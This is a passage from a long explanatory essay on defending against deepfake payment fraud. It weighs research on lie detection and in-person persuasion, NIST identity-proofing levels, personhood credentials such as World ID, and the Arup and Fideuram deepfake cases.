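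Even if the result holds up, it applies to people who had no reason to pretend, because White and colleagues kept the money decision secret until the conversation was over. A fraudster knows the purpose of the meeting in advance and prepares for it. In He and colleagues' experiment, where players knew about the decision beforehand, 7 of the 61 people who promised to cooperate broke their word for a possible gain of €4. How well people catch deliberate liars in person and how readily they comply with a visitor's request are separate questions.

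In the experiments, every face on the screen also belonged to the person speaking, so participants only had to judge how that person would behave. The finance officer who gets a call on Friday afternoon may have correctly judged years ago that the chief financial officer is trustworthy, but now has to find out whether the caller is the chief financial officer.

### Two colleagues who met once

Suppose the finance officer spent a day last spring with a purchasing manager from a foreign office. They got on well and have since worked together only by video. In the autumn, the manager appears on a call and asks the officer to send a supplier's payments to a new account.

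Rocco's results suggest that the two colleagues' trust from the spring could have survived the move to video, but the groups in that study went online only a day after meeting. Trust may weaken over longer periods. *Reverberation of communication* summarizes games in which contributions stayed high for a while after the researchers stopped letting people talk in person, then drifted back to their earlier level. White and colleagues did not know whether one initial meeting is enough or whether people need to meet again before each important decision. Regular video calls may also have helped maintain the two colleagues' trust, as long as each of them did what they had promised.

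If the real manager is on the call, the officer's trust has some basis. The officer could judge the manager's character during their day together, and months of reliable work have added better evidence than a handshake could. The officer could still be wrong, for example if the manager has since run into debt or believed a false story from someone else.

If the caller is a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of the manager, the same history makes the officer easier to fool, because the officer trusts a face, a voice and a way of talking that the fraudster has copied. Someone who had never met the manager might have asked more questions. Knowing the real person does not guarantee safety. The chairman of the Italian bank Fideuram, for example, knew the lawyer whom fraudsters cloned.

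The day in the spring can still help if the colleagues used it to prepare for a call like this. For instance, if the manager wrote down a phone number for the officer, the officer can hang up and dial it. This is an out-of-band check, which confirms a request over a separate channel that the person making the request did not supply. It works even if the two disliked each other, provided the manager still controls the phone.

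## Whether being in the room helps people resist persuasion

Calling a colleague back on a known number works even if the finance officer is a poor judge of people. Requiring the requester to appear in person depends more on the officer's judgment, because the officer still has to decide whether to do what the visitor asks. If people comply more readily in person and are no better at catching lies, the requirement could make a dishonest visitor more persuasive than they would have been by email.

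### Catching lies

In lie detection experiments, some people lie, others tell the truth, and judges try to tell which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the judges were right about 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

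Seeing the speaker did very little to help people detect lies. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who heard only the sound and 54% for those who had both. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges did better even with a written transcript than with silent video, and adding a picture to the sound made no significant difference. Bond and DePaulo suspected that a picture leads people to look for a stereotypical liar, who fidgets and avoids eye contact. On silent video, speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest executive who is anxious about a late payment could look like a fraud.

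Most of these judges watched or listened to recordings, but a meeting is more like the experiments in which the judge talked with the speaker. In direct comparisons, people in the conversation were no more accurate than onlookers, but they believed more of what they heard. Across all the experiments, people in the conversation judged 65% of statements to be true and were right 52% of the time, while onlookers judged 56% to be true and were right 54% of the time. These averages come from partly different experiments, but they imply that people accepted roughly 63% of the lies told to them directly, compared with 51% for onlookers. Bond and DePaulo attributed the difference to people's reluctance to imply that the person they are talking to is a liar.

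In 19 studies, experts such as police officers, judges and auditors were not clearly better than other people at detecting lies. People who had some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had none. The review left out pairs who already knew each other, but Bond and DePaulo noted that long-term acquaintances had also scored within a few points of 50%.

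Such small advantages are little help to a finance officer. Suppose 1,000 people ask for payments and ten of them are lying. An officer with the average judge's accuracy would catch about five liars and wrongly suspect more than 380 honest people. No company could work that way, so its staff would have to believe nearly everyone.

The experiments also prevented judges from gathering other evidence, which is what works best outside the laboratory. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and judges had to decide on the spot. People who describe how they discovered a real lie usually say that it took days, weeks or months and that they learned the truth from physical evidence or from someone else. The officer would probably learn more by checking the supplier's records than by watching the visitor's face.

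### Predicting who will cheat

A 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who is about to take advantage of them. In groups of three, 99 students talked for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of one-time game that He and colleagues used, with the other two. Cheating a cooperative partner paid $3 instead of $2, so anyone who planned to cheat had a reason to seem friendly. The students predicted each other's choices correctly 11 percentage points more often than chance.

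Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, objected to this definition of chance. Under it, if a fraction q of players cooperate and observers predict cooperation a fraction p of the time, random matching makes them right pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the time. When both fractions are 70%, for example, chance is 58%. But an observer who predicted cooperation every time would be right 70% of the time, so an observer with 69% accuracy would do worse than one who used no judgment.

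In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) avoided this problem by comparing predictions about people who cooperated with predictions about people who did not. They combined six studies, including the 1993 experiment and three of their own. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner did not. For example, if players expected 70% of partners who cheated to cooperate, they would expect it of about 84% of those who cooperated. People can therefore tell, but not well, whether a partner who has a reason to mislead them will cooperate, and they expect cooperation too often.

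Belot and colleagues found a similarly modest ability in people watching recordings. Their viewers saw a Dutch game show in which two finalists each chose to share a prize or grab it all. The median prize was €1,683, and players shared 43% of the time. On average, viewers rated the chance of sharing seven percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. Viewers could not tell true promises from false ones when players volunteered them. They did better when the host unexpectedly asked players what they intended, even though every player asked promised to share. An officer may therefore learn more from a surprise question than from a prepared reassurance, and can ask one by phone.

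Taking part in a conversation may even make it harder to judge the other person. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes, then play a prisoner's dilemma they hadn't been told about. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. People who later watched the conversations on video, without knowing about the game beforehand, predicted best, though they were reliably accurate only about the opposite sex. One possible reason is that trying to make a good impression distracts people from judging others.

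Some evidence does favor meeting in person. Manson and colleagues cited a 2012 experiment by David DeSteno and others, in which strangers who talked in person predicted each other's choices better than strangers who used a web chat. White and colleagues found that talking in person had a similar advantage over video. But people had no reason to pretend in either experiment, because the decision about money came as a surprise. The experiments that gave them a reason, such as the one in 1993, did not compare talking in person with talking through a screen.

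### Saying yes in person

The evidence that people comply more in person is stronger. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email, with nearly the same script. On average, 7.15 of the ten agreed in person and 0.21 by email, a 34-fold difference. The students had expected about five to agree either way.

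An email that nobody opens counts as a refusal, which could account for much of this gap. A second experiment partly avoided this problem by approaching people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1 and asking them to proofread a document for free. An average of 5.43 out of seven people agreed in person, a little over twice the 2.43 out of seven who agreed by email. The email result is uncertain because only 44 of the 210 people who received the email completed the paid questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns had to resample their answers to represent the full group.

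People asked in person said they trusted the requester more and would feel more uncomfortable refusing. The requests in these experiments were harmless, but a fraudster would benefit just as much from the extra trust.

The same two researchers later compared in-person requests with calls. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes experiments with 490 requesters and 1,490 people who responded to them. The requesters asked for help proofreading half a page. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, reported that participants each asked five friends, and that asking in person worked better than video calls, phone calls or recorded messages. In a second experiment, video and phone calls both worked better than email.

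According to the National Association of Realtors, which represents American estate agents, asking in person is 67% more effective than calling, and calling is 86% more effective than emailing. Together these figures suggest that asking in person is about three times as effective as emailing. This is a better guide than the 34-fold figure to how an officer might respond to a known colleague. Video had no clear advantage over sound alone, as in Bos and colleagues' game, so the pressure to agree may come more from sharing a room with someone than from seeing their face. Bohns said that people often agree to things they would rather not do "because they feel bad saying 'no' in the moment."

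### Canvassers and salespeople

Political campaigns have tested in-person persuasion on a much larger scale. For *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) delivered nonpartisan reminders to vote to people in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. According to *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, they randomly assigned 29,380 registered voters to different combinations of visits, letters and calls, or to no contact. A conversation at the door raised turnout by 8.7 percentage points among the people canvassers could reach. Each letter raised it by about half a point, and the calls had no detectable effect.

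The canvassers and callers used similar scripts, but the calls came from professional phone banks and lasted only 30 seconds. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of presence from the effects of the callers' manner or haste. *Getting Out the Vote*, from EGAP, a network of researchers who run political experiments, says most later studies agree that personal contact is especially powerful.

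Getting people to vote is easier than changing their minds, since many already think they should vote. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether a visit could reduce prejudice against transgender people. In Miami, 56 canvassers visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether this helped them understand what transgender people go through. Another group talked about recycling instead. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door.

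The conversations about prejudice made voters' feelings toward transgender people about ten points warmer on a survey's feeling thermometer, and acceptance was still higher three months later. The voters also remained more supportive of an anti-discrimination law after watching an ad attacking such laws. Because the comparison group also had a visitor, the experiment does not show whether a phone call would have worked as well. But it shows that a stranger can change someone's views for months in one short visit. The canvassers said whom they represented and showed a video with arguments on both sides, but a less scrupulous visitor could ask people to talk about painful memories too.

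Lawmakers have long treated a salesperson's presence as a source of pressure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel most purchases of $25 or more made at home. It does not cover sales made entirely by phone, by mail or online. European Union law gives buyers 14 days to cancel online purchases, because they cannot inspect the goods first, and the same period to cancel doorstep purchases, because they may have been taken by surprise or felt pressure to agree.

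A cooling-off period lets people reconsider after the seller has gone, when refusing is less awkward. It works for someone who buys a vacuum cleaner because the seller has to refund the money. A fraudster won't refund a payment, so the delay has to come before the money moves. The finance officer could meet the visitor in the morning, promise nothing, and decide in the afternoon with a colleague who was not in the room.

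### Robots in the room

People can also feel pressure to comply when a robot, rather than a human, is in the room with them. Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments compared robots in the same room with robots on video and animated characters on a screen. People generally found the robots in the room more persuasive and liked them more. They responded to robots on video much as they did to animated characters, which suggests that being in the room mattered more than having a mechanical body. In an experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues at Yale, a robot asked people to put a pile of books in the trash. People were more willing to do it when the robot was beside them than when it was on a live video feed.

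Engineers can also choose a robot's gestures. Manson and colleagues described a second experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, in which people expected a humanoid robot to share less money with them when it crossed its arms, leaned back, and touched its hands and face than when it made other gestures. Manson and colleagues found that these four gestures did not predict which people would cheat, so a robot that avoided them might gain trust without deserving it.

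None of these robots could pass as a human colleague, so a company that insisted on seeing its chief financial officer in person would not accept one. But a robot can persuade people without impersonating anyone. A sales robot in a shop, for example, could keep talking to customers without tiring and exert some of the social pressure of meeting in person. It would still cost money to build and move, and the police could seize it and look for its owner.

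### Fewer persuaders with more power

Defenders of meetings can accept that presence makes each persuader more powerful but argue that it greatly reduces how many people one persuader can reach. In Harvard Business Review's *A Face-to-Face Request Is 34 Times More Successful than an Email*, Bohns estimated that asking six people in person gets as many agreements as emailing 200. At the illustrative prices used earlier, six visits would cost $150 and 200 emails would cost $2. An AI system could also send another 200 emails a moment later, while a human visitor would need time to travel between houses.

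Besides the risk of arrest, which a gang can shift to a courier, a visitor who lives nearby has a reputation to protect.

Total losses equal the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per successful attempt. If requiring a visit cut the number of attempts to a hundredth and tripled the success rate, while the average loss stayed the same, total losses would fall by 97%. But fraudsters who had already picked out a rich company might only halve their attempts. If their success rate also tripled, the losses they caused would rise by 50%.

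The experiments so far don't show which of these cases is correct. Roghanizad and Bohns's requesters were all honest, and the lie-detection studies rarely gave judges any incentive to be right. A better test would have honest and dishonest people make the same requests in person, by video and in writing, with the target's own money at stake, and would record how many requests of each kind people accepted. If people accepted 90% of honest requests and 60% of dishonest ones in person, compared with 60% and 30% by video, the gap would be 30 points either way, but twice as many frauds would succeed in person.

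The remaining data would have to come from police and bank records, including how many people fraudsters approach through each channel, how much each victim loses and how often fraudsters who visit in person are arrested. Researchers would also need to know whether staff who have met a visitor skip checks they would have made on an email. If so, meeting in person could raise losses even among people who are no more likely to comply face to face.

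## Proving who someone is and proving someone is a person

Meeting in person shows a finance officer whether a visitor is a colleague the officer knows, but it does little to help the officer catch a liar. Identity checks are meant to provide similar evidence of who someone is when that person is a stranger or far away. Different checks establish different facts, and fraudsters benefit when people assume a check established more than it did.

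### Four claims a check can support

| Claim | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This is a named person | A bank clerk compares a customer's face with a passport photo | The passport could be a forgery |
| This is the same party as before | A customer logs in with a password | A thief could have the password, or the customer could have given a false name at the start |
| This is some human | A website asks for a live video of a face | The same person could have passed the check under 50 other names |
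| This is a human not already counted | An election official inks each voter's finger | The voter could be anyone |

On Friday afternoon, the finance officer needs to know that the caller is the chief financial officer, or at least the same person the finance officer has talked to every week for six years. Knowing that the caller is human would hardly help, since fraudsters are human too. For the supplier's two hundred warm reviews, the finance officer needs some assurance that two hundred different people wrote them, but doesn't need to know their names.

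### Identity proofing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on how federal agencies should check people's identities online. The current version, SP 800-63-4, came out in July 2025. It treats identity proofing and authentication separately. Identity proofing establishes at enrollment that an applicant is the person named in the records. Authentication checks later that whoever is present holds the credential from that enrollment.

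*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three steps. First, the provider collects enough documents and details to single out one person among everyone it serves. It then checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant. A thief with someone else's real passport should fail only this last check.

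NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out three levels of proofing.

| Level | Evidence of identity | Where the check takes place | Attacks it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One document, such as an employee card, or a digital equivalent | Online or on site, with or without a trained agent | Mass automated sign-ups and invented people |
| 2 | Two documents, at least one of them strong, or one electronic passport | Same as level 1 | Targeted attacks, stolen documents and simple forgeries |
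| 3 | Same as level 2, plus a biometric sample, such as a face scan | On site, with a trained agent | Sophisticated forgeries and deception |

Only level 3 requires applicants to come in person. Even then, the agent can watch by video from elsewhere while the applicant uses a kiosk that the provider controls. This makes sense if the main danger is false video, because a fraudster controls the camera and computer at home but not at the kiosk. An agent in the same room has to look for putty or glue on the applicant's face or fingers.

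Level 2 can also depend on an earlier physical meeting. An electronic passport is enough by itself for Level 2 partly because the state that issued it has already confirmed in person that the holder exists.

Temoshok and colleagues warned that every kind of remote proofing is vulnerable to forged media. In an injection attack, a fraudster inserts a deepfake between the camera and the software or person judging the video. Comparing the face with a passport photo doesn't prevent this, because the deepfake shows the right face. Providers therefore have to look for virtual cameras and signs of tampering. An agent who attends by video also has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. Temoshok and colleagues expected these measures to make attacks harder but not to stop them all.

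The minimum standards for automated checks allow document scanners to accept up to 10% of forged documents. Liveness checks, which test whether the camera is seeing a living face, must accept fewer than 7% of impostors. If the two checks failed independently, up to about seven in 1,000 attempts with a forged document and a fake face would get past both. The true figure could be higher, because a fraudster who can beat one check may also be good at beating the other. Even at a low success rate, fraud can be profitable if each attempt costs little.

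Stricter proofing also excludes some honest people. NIST's guidelines let providers use trained staff, called trusted referees, to help applicants who lack the usual documents, such as homeless people and disaster victims. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for them.

### Authentication

Few people would accept repeating the whole proofing process every time they logged in. Authentication instead checks for something linked to the account at enrollment, such as a password, a phone or a security key.

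NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels. The lowest requires one factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two, such as a password and a physical device. The highest requires a secret key that cannot leave its device and a login method that stays secure even if the user lands on a fake website.

A login is evidence of who was using a device at the time, and it weakens over time because someone else may take over the device. NIST therefore recommends that users log in again at least every 30 days at the lowest level and every 24 hours at the middle one, and requires it every 12 hours at the highest. It also recommends a new login after an hour of inactivity at the middle level and after 15 minutes at the highest.

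None of these levels requires the service to know the user's name. NIST allows a login to identify someone only by a pseudonym, so a bank could be very sure it was dealing with the same customer as last month without having established who that customer was. If a fraudster opened the account with forged papers, stronger authentication would not reveal the forgery, because it only makes the bank more certain that the same person is logging in.

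Authentication doesn't show that a human is present. A program can hold a password or a key, and people increasingly give AI agents access to their accounts.

### Why counting people needs a certifier

Logging in or showing a document doesn't stop one person from opening many accounts unless someone compares the accounts. Without that comparison, Sybil attacks like the one behind the supplier's reviews are possible. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes the alternative as a trusted agency that certifies identities.

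To see why, suppose a website knows nothing about its users and sets each of them a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. An attacker with a hundred computers can pose as a hundred users. If the website tests people at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer to pose as any number of users. If the website instead admits newcomers when existing users vouch for them, a large enough group of fake users can vouch for more fakes. The exceptions Douceur found require everyone to have about the same resources and to take the test at the same time.

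Later researchers looked for practical ways to limit the damage without a central authority. SybilGuard used networks of friends, on the theory that an attacker can create any number of accounts but has more trouble getting real people to befriend them. Its designers acknowledged that an authority could easily control these attacks by issuing one credential per person, for example based on government ID numbers. But they doubted that people worldwide would trust the same authority, or that many would be willing to give it sensitive information.

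### A personhood credential step by step

Adler and colleagues proposed a way to use certifiers without letting them track people across the internet. Suppose a forum wants to give each person one account.

To enroll, an applicant goes to an issuer, such as a government office with a list of tax numbers. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received one of its credentials, then puts a credential on the applicant's phone. The issuer keeps as little information as possible about who got which credential. Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers so that people could choose one they trusted.

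When the applicant later signs up to the forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic illustration, someone wants to prove to a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colors. The friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees color can always tell whether the friend swapped them. A bluffer would be right half the time, and would have only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After enough rounds, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but hasn't learned which is red. Similarly, the phone proves to the forum that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

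The forum also has to recognize anyone who tries to sign up twice. In one common design, the phone holds a secret number s that even the issuer doesn't know, and uses it to compute a pseudonym P = F(s, site). The function F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof covers this calculation too, so the holder can't invent a new pseudonym.

The forum receives the same pseudonym every time this person tries to join, so it can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. A dating site would receive a different pseudonym, and the two sites could not tell that they shared a member, even with the issuer's help. This property is called unlinkability. Because people can lose credentials or pass them on, Adler and colleagues also required that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove themselves again.

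A credential proving that its holder is a real person could help the finance officer judge the supplier's reviews. It would not help with the phone call, because a fraudster is a real person and can get a credential honestly. The privacy that protects a forum's members would also prevent the officer from finding out whose credential it was.

### Gatherings and iris scans

However sound its mathematics, a personhood credential is only as reliable as the issuer's check that each applicant is a person who has not already received one. Proposals differ in the evidence they use for this check.

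The computer scientist Bryan Ford and his colleague Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several gatherings held at the same time. The organizers close the doors at a set hour and give each person one credential on the way out. Nobody has to show a document or give a name, because a person can't be in two places at once. The idea comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, since everyone has one body and takes the test at the same time.

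The scheme's main weakness is that organizers could invent a gathering or hand out extra credentials. Visitors from other gatherings could watch them, but that makes the scheme harder to run. Night-shift workers, people with certain disabilities and people who live far from a gathering might also be excluded, and everyone would have to return regularly to renew their credentials. An online network called Idena tried to avoid the travel by having its members take tests at the same time on their own computers. But AI can now solve many of the puzzles that used to distinguish humans online, so checking people in person is safer than testing them online.

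World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises with the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and eyes. If the person has not enrolled before, World issues them a digital credential called a World ID. The credential uses zero-knowledge proofs and a separate pseudonym for each setting, much as Adler and colleagues proposed. World says it has verified about 18 million people.

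Faces would be much less suitable than irises for counting this many people. NIST's guidelines allow a system that compares two faces to confuse different people up to once in 10,000 comparisons, which is fine for checking a traveler against a passport. At that rate, however, a newcomer would wrongly match an average of 1,800 of World's 18 million members. NIST's limit for searches of this kind is a false alarm for one newcomer in 1,000, so the system could confuse two people only about once in 18 billion comparisons. Irises have far more distinguishing detail than faces, and they differ even between identical twins.

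Unlike a pseudonym party, an Orb can enroll people one at a time, on any day, but they have to trust the company's hardware and its database search. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up. Its 18 million members are about one in 450 people worldwide, so for now a missing World ID is no reason to suspect anyone.

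### State documents and the case of Alice

The European Union is building on the records governments already keep of who their residents are. A 2024 regulation requires each member state to offer people a free digital wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a signed identity record that must be unique within that state, though someone with papers from two countries might still be able to get a record from each.

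If a visitor's wallet proved personhood by showing its record in the ordinary way, websites could recognize the record and work together to track its owner. Anyone who queries a wallet also has to register first, which would be impractical for millions of small websites. Porcelli's design, the Clear Human Web, would solve both problems by placing an issuer between the wallets and the sites.

In Porcelli's example, a woman called Alice reads three sites, A, B and C. Her browser requests tokens from the issuer, which requires her wallet to show that it holds a valid identity record but doesn't request her name or any other details. The issuer then signs a fixed number of tokens, which expire after a set period. When Alice visits site A, her browser sends a token, and the site checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer.

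The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. In simplified form, the browser picks a random number m for the token and a second random number r to disguise it. It sends the issuer m × rᵉ, where e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to the power of its secret key, d. With these keys, raising a number to the power e and then d gives back the original number, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. The issuer therefore returns mᵈ × r. The browser divides by r to get mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m.

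Site A learns that someone with an identity record vouched for the visit, but not that it was Alice. The issuer knows that her wallet obtained tokens, but not where she spent them. Even if the three sites and the issuer pooled their records, they could not tell from the tokens that the same person had visited all three. They might still link the visits through her network address, or through the timing if she collected tokens just before a visit. If a government ran the issuer, it could learn who had obtained tokens and how often, but it could not tell from the tokens what those people read.

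In the ideal version, each site counts Alice once. Adding up the visitors to sites A, B and C would count her three times, and nobody could correct the total without breaking the privacy the design is meant to provide.

The version that could run on today's wallets counts people much less reliably. Each token is good for one visit to a site, so issuers have to give each person enough for normal browsing. If an issuer gives everyone 200 tokens a month, Alice could use hers to visit 200 sites or to pose as 200 different visitors to one site. If that site accepts several issuers, the maximum number of visitors she could pose as is the total number of tokens they give her that month.

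Users can get around this limit. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and today's wallets let users delete a pseudonym and get another. Alice could do this repeatedly and collect 200 new tokens each time. Porcelli acknowledged that the limit will apply to each person only when wallets restrict people to one pseudonym per issuer. For now, the design provides good evidence that a human is behind a visit, but only weak evidence that the same human hasn't visited before.

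The person behind a visit may not be the one reading, since Alice can let a program spend her tokens. Site publishers would get a similar badge showing that a person vouched for the web address, but Porcelli noted that a machine could still have written the page.

### A badge on a video call

World has begun to sell its credential as a defense against deepfakes in business meetings. This use tests whether proof of personhood can help in a case like the finance officer's. World ID for Zoom became available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) explains that the system compares the Orb's photo of the person's face, a live selfie from the World app, and frames from the Zoom video. If they match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on that person's video.

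A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer could attack this check in two ways. The fraudster could use the executive's World ID, but this would require the executive's phone, where the signed Orb photo is stored, and a deepfake good enough to pass both the selfie and the video comparison. Or the fraudster could use their own World ID, but a deepfake of the executive on the video would not match the fraudster's Orb photo, so the check should fail.

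At the moment of the check, the badge is fairly good evidence that the face on the screen belongs to a real person who enrolled at an Orb, but it doesn't establish that person's name. If the finance officer recognizes the chief financial officer's face, the badge makes it much less likely that the face is a deepfake. But a fraudster could pass the check with their own face, type in the executive's name, and fool a new employee who had never seen the executive, unless the company controlled who could use that name.

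The evidence gets weaker as time passes after the check. By default, one check keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours, and employers can extend this to up to 30 days. Suppose a company chooses 30 days and its chief financial officer passes the check on October 1. The badge is still active on October 30, when someone joins a call from the same account and asks for $400,000.

The badge is then evidence of who was in front of the camera 29 days earlier. A thief who took over the account on October 20 would have taken over the badge too. A fraudster could also pass the check with their own face and switch on a deepfake of the executive an hour later. Both attacks would fail if the software kept comparing the video with the Orb photo while it displayed the badge. Otherwise, the finance officer could be looking at a deepfake marked "Human," which might be more convincing than one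 with no badge.

NIST's time limits are only a rough comparison because they apply to logins, not badges. A 30-day badge matches the limit for the lowest level, which NIST describes as giving only basic confidence. The 24-hour default matches the middle level, where users should also have to log in again after an hour of inactivity. Neither seems strict enough for a $400,000 payment, and Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reported that Zoom had suggested using the system for financial approvals.

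The finance officer can get better evidence by asking for a new check. The Next Web (2026) reported that participants can ask someone to verify themselves mid-call, and that hosts can require a check before anyone joins. The sensible time to ask is just after the caller mentions the payment, since a check at the start leaves time for someone else to take the caller's place or for the caller to switch on a deepfake. The officer would have to remember to ask while an apparent superior was rushing them, so a company would do better to require the check for every large payment.

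Even a new check verifies only the person, so an executive who had believed a fraudster's story about the supplier would pass it easily. An out-of-band check, in which the employee hangs up and dials the executive's known number, is also much easier and requires no iris scan. The World ID check is more useful when the two people have no trusted number for each other but know each other's faces.

### Objections to scanning irises

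Authorities in several countries have objected to how World collects biometric data. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, after finding that its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive." In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in the country, after finding that World had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency, WLD. In October 2025, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered the company behind World to stop collecting biometric data, because it considered the tokens an "undue influence" that invalidated people's consent.

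World also faced bans or regulatory enforcement in other countries, including Spain, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*.

World replies that people keep control of their own images. The Orb's signed photo stays on the user's phone. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, said people understand that they don't have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone else at World, and he pointed to the project's open-source code as evidence. Zoom said neither it nor the other people on a call receive any of the data.

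If the system works as World describes, it reduces the harm a thief could do by breaking into the company's servers. This matters because people can't replace a stolen iris pattern as they would a password. The system doesn't address the objection in Kenya and the Philippines, which was about why people had agreed to the scan. It only partly addresses the objection of the Hong Kong commissioner, who opposed collecting the images at all.

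The Zoom product could raise the question of consent again, because World is offering to put Orbs in its clients' offices so that employees can enroll at work. Even without an offer of cryptocurrency, many employees may find it hard to refuse a scan that their employer wants. People find it difficult to turn down even a stranger's request in person, and an employer also has a say over their pay and promotion.

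Employers can reduce this pressure by offering an alternative. Temoshok and colleagues required explicit, informed consent for biometrics in identity proofing. At level 2, an applicant can avoid automated face comparison, for example by returning a code that the provider has mailed to a verified postal address. Mailing a code makes large-scale fraud slower and more expensive, although a family member could intercept the letter. A company could similarly let an executive who refuses the Orb approve payments by answering a call to a known number.

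## Deepfake fraud and the checks it defeated

Fraudsters had been using fake voices and faces against large companies for more than two years by the time Zoom began offering its badge for verified callers in October 2026. Many victims looked for proof before they paid, but they accepted a familiar face on a screen, a voice they knew or a lawyer's confirmation, all supplied by the fraudsters.

### Arup's video meeting

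Arup is a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In January 2024, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction," apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee at first suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024).

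The employee stopped doubting after seeing and hearing the chief financial officer and several other colleagues in a video meeting, but all of them were deepfakes. Business Insider India, citing a Hong Kong broadcaster and the police, reported that the fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available recordings.

The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Dezeen reported that the fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters. The police learned of it on January 29 and had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) covered the case a week later.

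Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. The fraudsters never had to log in as the chief financial officer, so stronger passwords or security keys on the executive's account would have made no difference. Those protections might have helped if staff could discuss payments only in Arup-hosted meetings that required a company login. The fraudsters would then have had to break into an account as well as imitate the executive.

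Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who described the case to reporters, believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added AI-generated voices. If so, they could use the fakes to give orders but probably not to hold much of a conversation, and an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

### Fideuram's second voice

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026, its chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender asked for urgent transfers, saying the group would otherwise miss an international deal.

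Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which drew on reporting by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, explained why the request seemed plausible. The false Messina claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. The total was close to €100 million, normal for this kind of deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

Molesini then got a call from someone who claimed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognized the voice, but it was a clone. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details. Molesini asked Fideuram's finance director to start the transfers, and €95 million left the bank, mostly for China and Hong Kong.

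According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which cites two unnamed sources, Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. About €53 million was recovered, but about €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. These figures leave about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

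Molesini seemed to have two independent sources, the chief executive and the lawyer. A second source is useful only if a fraudster would have trouble faking it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in ten urgent, secret requests is a fraud, and that every genuine one comes with a call from a lawyer. If only one fraud in 20 came with such a call, hearing from the lawyer would reduce the chance of fraud from 10% to about 0.6%, but if every fraud came with one, the chance would still be 10%. Voice cloning makes the call easier to fake, so the call is weaker evidence than it was.

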